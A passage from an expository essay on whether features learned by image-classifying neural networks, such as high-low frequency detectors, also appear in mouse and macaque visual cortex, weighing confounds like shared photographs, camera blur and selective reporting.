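Photographs are another shared influence. People choose what to photograph, put it near the middle and bring it into focus, and networks learn from the results. Training pictures affect what a network shares with others. Mahner and colleagues compared four networks with the same design and found an average universality of 0.056 for one trained only on faces, 0.086 for one trained on scenes, and 0.102 and 0.106 for two trained on varied objects. Seven other networks, trained on different web-scale collections, had unusually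 similar scores. But people took most of the photographs on the web too, so this similarity doesn't show that the choice of pictures hardly matters as long as they are varied.

Experimenters then show animals photographs from the same collections. Ding and colleagues showed mice ImageNet pictures, and Mahner and colleagues used recordings of IT responses to THINGS images. Looking at photographs for an hour and a half probably doesn't change an adult mouse's tuning much. But the photographs limit what researchers can find, so features that matter in photographs are the most likely to be found in both networks and brains.

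Using models of biological neurons can also make brains and artificial networks look more alike than they are, since a digital twin is itself an artificial network. Ding and colleagues guarded against this by testing the two-part structure in living neurons, but they didn't test the difference in frequency that way.

Finally, people choose which resemblances to report. A network has many families of units, so someone who compares a newly described neuron with all of them is likely to find one that looks similar. If there were 50 families and each had a 2% chance of loosely resembling the neuron, the chance of at least one resemblance would be 64%. Reporting only the best pair of layers creates the same problem. The problem is less serious for high-low frequency detectors, because neuroscientists had named them as a possible prediction for biology years before the mouse result.

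### Could blurred backgrounds explain the detectors?

Photographers often blur the background to make the subject stand out. This leaves fine detail on one side of the subject's outline and a coarse pattern on the other, which is what a high-low frequency detector responds to. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports that the photographs that excited one unit were most often of a sharply focused, textured object in front of a blurry background, and mentions bokeh, the photographers' word for the look of out-of-focus areas. The network might therefore have learned a side effect of camera lenses rather than a feature useful to any visual system.

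Some of the evidence counts against the idea that the unit formed because of blurred backgrounds. It also responded to brushed metal next to a shiny screen and to the text of a watermark, neither of which requires a blurred background. The version of AlexNet trained on Places also had candidate detectors, although that dataset's pictures of whole scenes probably contain less background blur. But the top photographs show only what excites a unit after training. A unit could form because of blurred backgrounds and then respond to other changes in frequency too.

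The mouse result helps here, because a mouse's eye blurs backgrounds much less than a camera with a wide lens. The blur of a background point, measured as an angle in radians, is approximately:

blur ≈ *A* × |1/*d*₁ − 1/*d*₂|

Here *A* is the width of the lens opening or pupil, *d*₁ is the distance in focus and *d*₂ is the distance to the background, all in metres. A lens with a 25-millimetre opening focused at 1 metre blurs a background 5 metres away by just over 1 degree. In a photograph 40 degrees wide and 224 pixels across, that is about six pixels, enough to remove most fine texture.

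A mouse with a pupil 1 millimetre wide, looking at the same scene, would have a blur of only about 0.05 degrees. Even with its eye focused 5 centimetres away and the background half a metre away, the blur would be only about 1 degree. The finest stripes in Ding and colleagues' bird images repeated every 6 degrees, so this much blur would hardly affect them. If mouse neurons prefer a contrast between these frequencies, they probably didn't acquire the preference from out-of-focus backgrounds.

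The mice saw photographs, some of which presumably had blurred backgrounds. The digital twins learned from the responses to those photographs, so blur could conceivably have affected the frequencies they predicted. But Ding and colleagues ran simulated simple and complex cells through the same procedure and found hardly any such bias, so the photographs alone don't seem to create it.

That leaves two main possibilities. Both systems may have learned from something that occurs with or without a camera, such as a textured object in front of a smoother surface, in which case the match supports universality. Or the network may have learned from blur and the mouse from something else. The match would then be weaker evidence that the feature is generally useful, because the network might not have learned it from pictures that were entirely in focus.

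Researchers could separate these possibilities by training the same network on two sets of computer-generated scenes, one sharp throughout and the other showing the same scenes with blurred backgrounds. If the detectors formed in both cases, camera blur would not be necessary. If they formed only with blur, their presence in the four ImageNet networks would be evidence more about photography than about vision. Schubert and colleagues can imagine an artificial dataset on which the detectors would not form, but they expect to find them with most practical datasets.

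### Why does a match count for more than a failed search?

Let *D* be the probability that a whole search finds a counterpart if one exists, and *F* the probability that it reports one if none exists. A reported match multiplies the odds that a counterpart exists by *D*/*F*. A failed search multiplies the odds that none exists by (1 − *F*)/(1 − *D*). The table shows both factors when false matches are rare (*F* = 0.01).

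| Chance that the search finds an existing counterpart | A match multiplies the odds of presence by | A failure multiplies the odds of absence by |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 50 | 2 |
| 95% | 95 | 20 |

Even a weak search is therefore worth running, because finding a match would be informative, even though not finding one would barely change anyone's mind. Most searches of cortex are probably closer to the top row than the bottom, because they use small samples and unsuitable images. A match is much less informative if the standard for matching is loose. If the 20% search also had a 10% chance of a false match, finding a match would only double the odds.

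A single match or mismatch is only one data point about universality. One match does not show that most features are shared, and one unit without a counterpart would not refute Olah and colleagues, because they did not claim that every feature recurs everywhere. The matches that people discuss are also a biased sample, since a unit that resembles a known neuron is more interesting to write about than one that resembles nothing.

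A fairer test would choose units at random before looking at any brain data, search for all of them in the same way, and use planted matches to estimate how often the search succeeds. Suppose that researchers looked for 50 random units, found convincing matches for 12, and knew that their search would find 40% of existing counterparts. If false matches were negligible, about 30 of the 50 units would have counterparts:

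12 / 0.4 = 30

That would estimate how universal the network's features are, at least for one brain area and one standard of similarity. Nobody seems to have done this yet.

### Shared by networks, shared with brains

A feature can be common to many networks and absent from every brain, because networks share things with one another, such as training data, that they don't share with animals. For example, many web photographs have watermarks. If every network trained on these photographs developed a unit for watermarks, the unit would be universal among those networks, but nobody would expect to find it in a mouse.

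Agreement among untrained networks did not go with similarity to the brain. Some untrained networks had dimensions that recurred more often in other untrained networks, but this was almost unrelated to how well they predicted macaque IT (r = 0.06). Among trained networks, the correlation was 0.74. The reason networks agree therefore matters as well as how much they agree.

A network can also share fewer features with an animal if the two receive different visual information. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that two systems may not converge completely if their sensors capture different information, as when touch conveys shape but not colour. A network trained on sharp colour photographs may have features for detail too fine for a mouse to see, and a mouse may have features for ultraviolet light, which ordinary photographs don't record.

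Conversely, a feature that occurs in only one network may still exist in a brain. Universality scores depend on which networks are compared, and most of the 162 learned to recognise varied objects or scenes. The network trained only on faces had very low universality, but macaque IT contains patches of neurons that respond most strongly to faces, and some of these might match that network's features better than they match those of a typical object classifier. The low score could also be partly due to the THINGS photographs, which show objects and give a face network little to distinguish.

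Even the model-specific halves of the 162 networks predicted people's odd-one-out choices slightly better than guessing, so a researcher can't rule out a biological counterpart for a strange unit by showing that no other network has it. The "unique" units that Muzellec and Kar describe are different, because other networks may well contain them.
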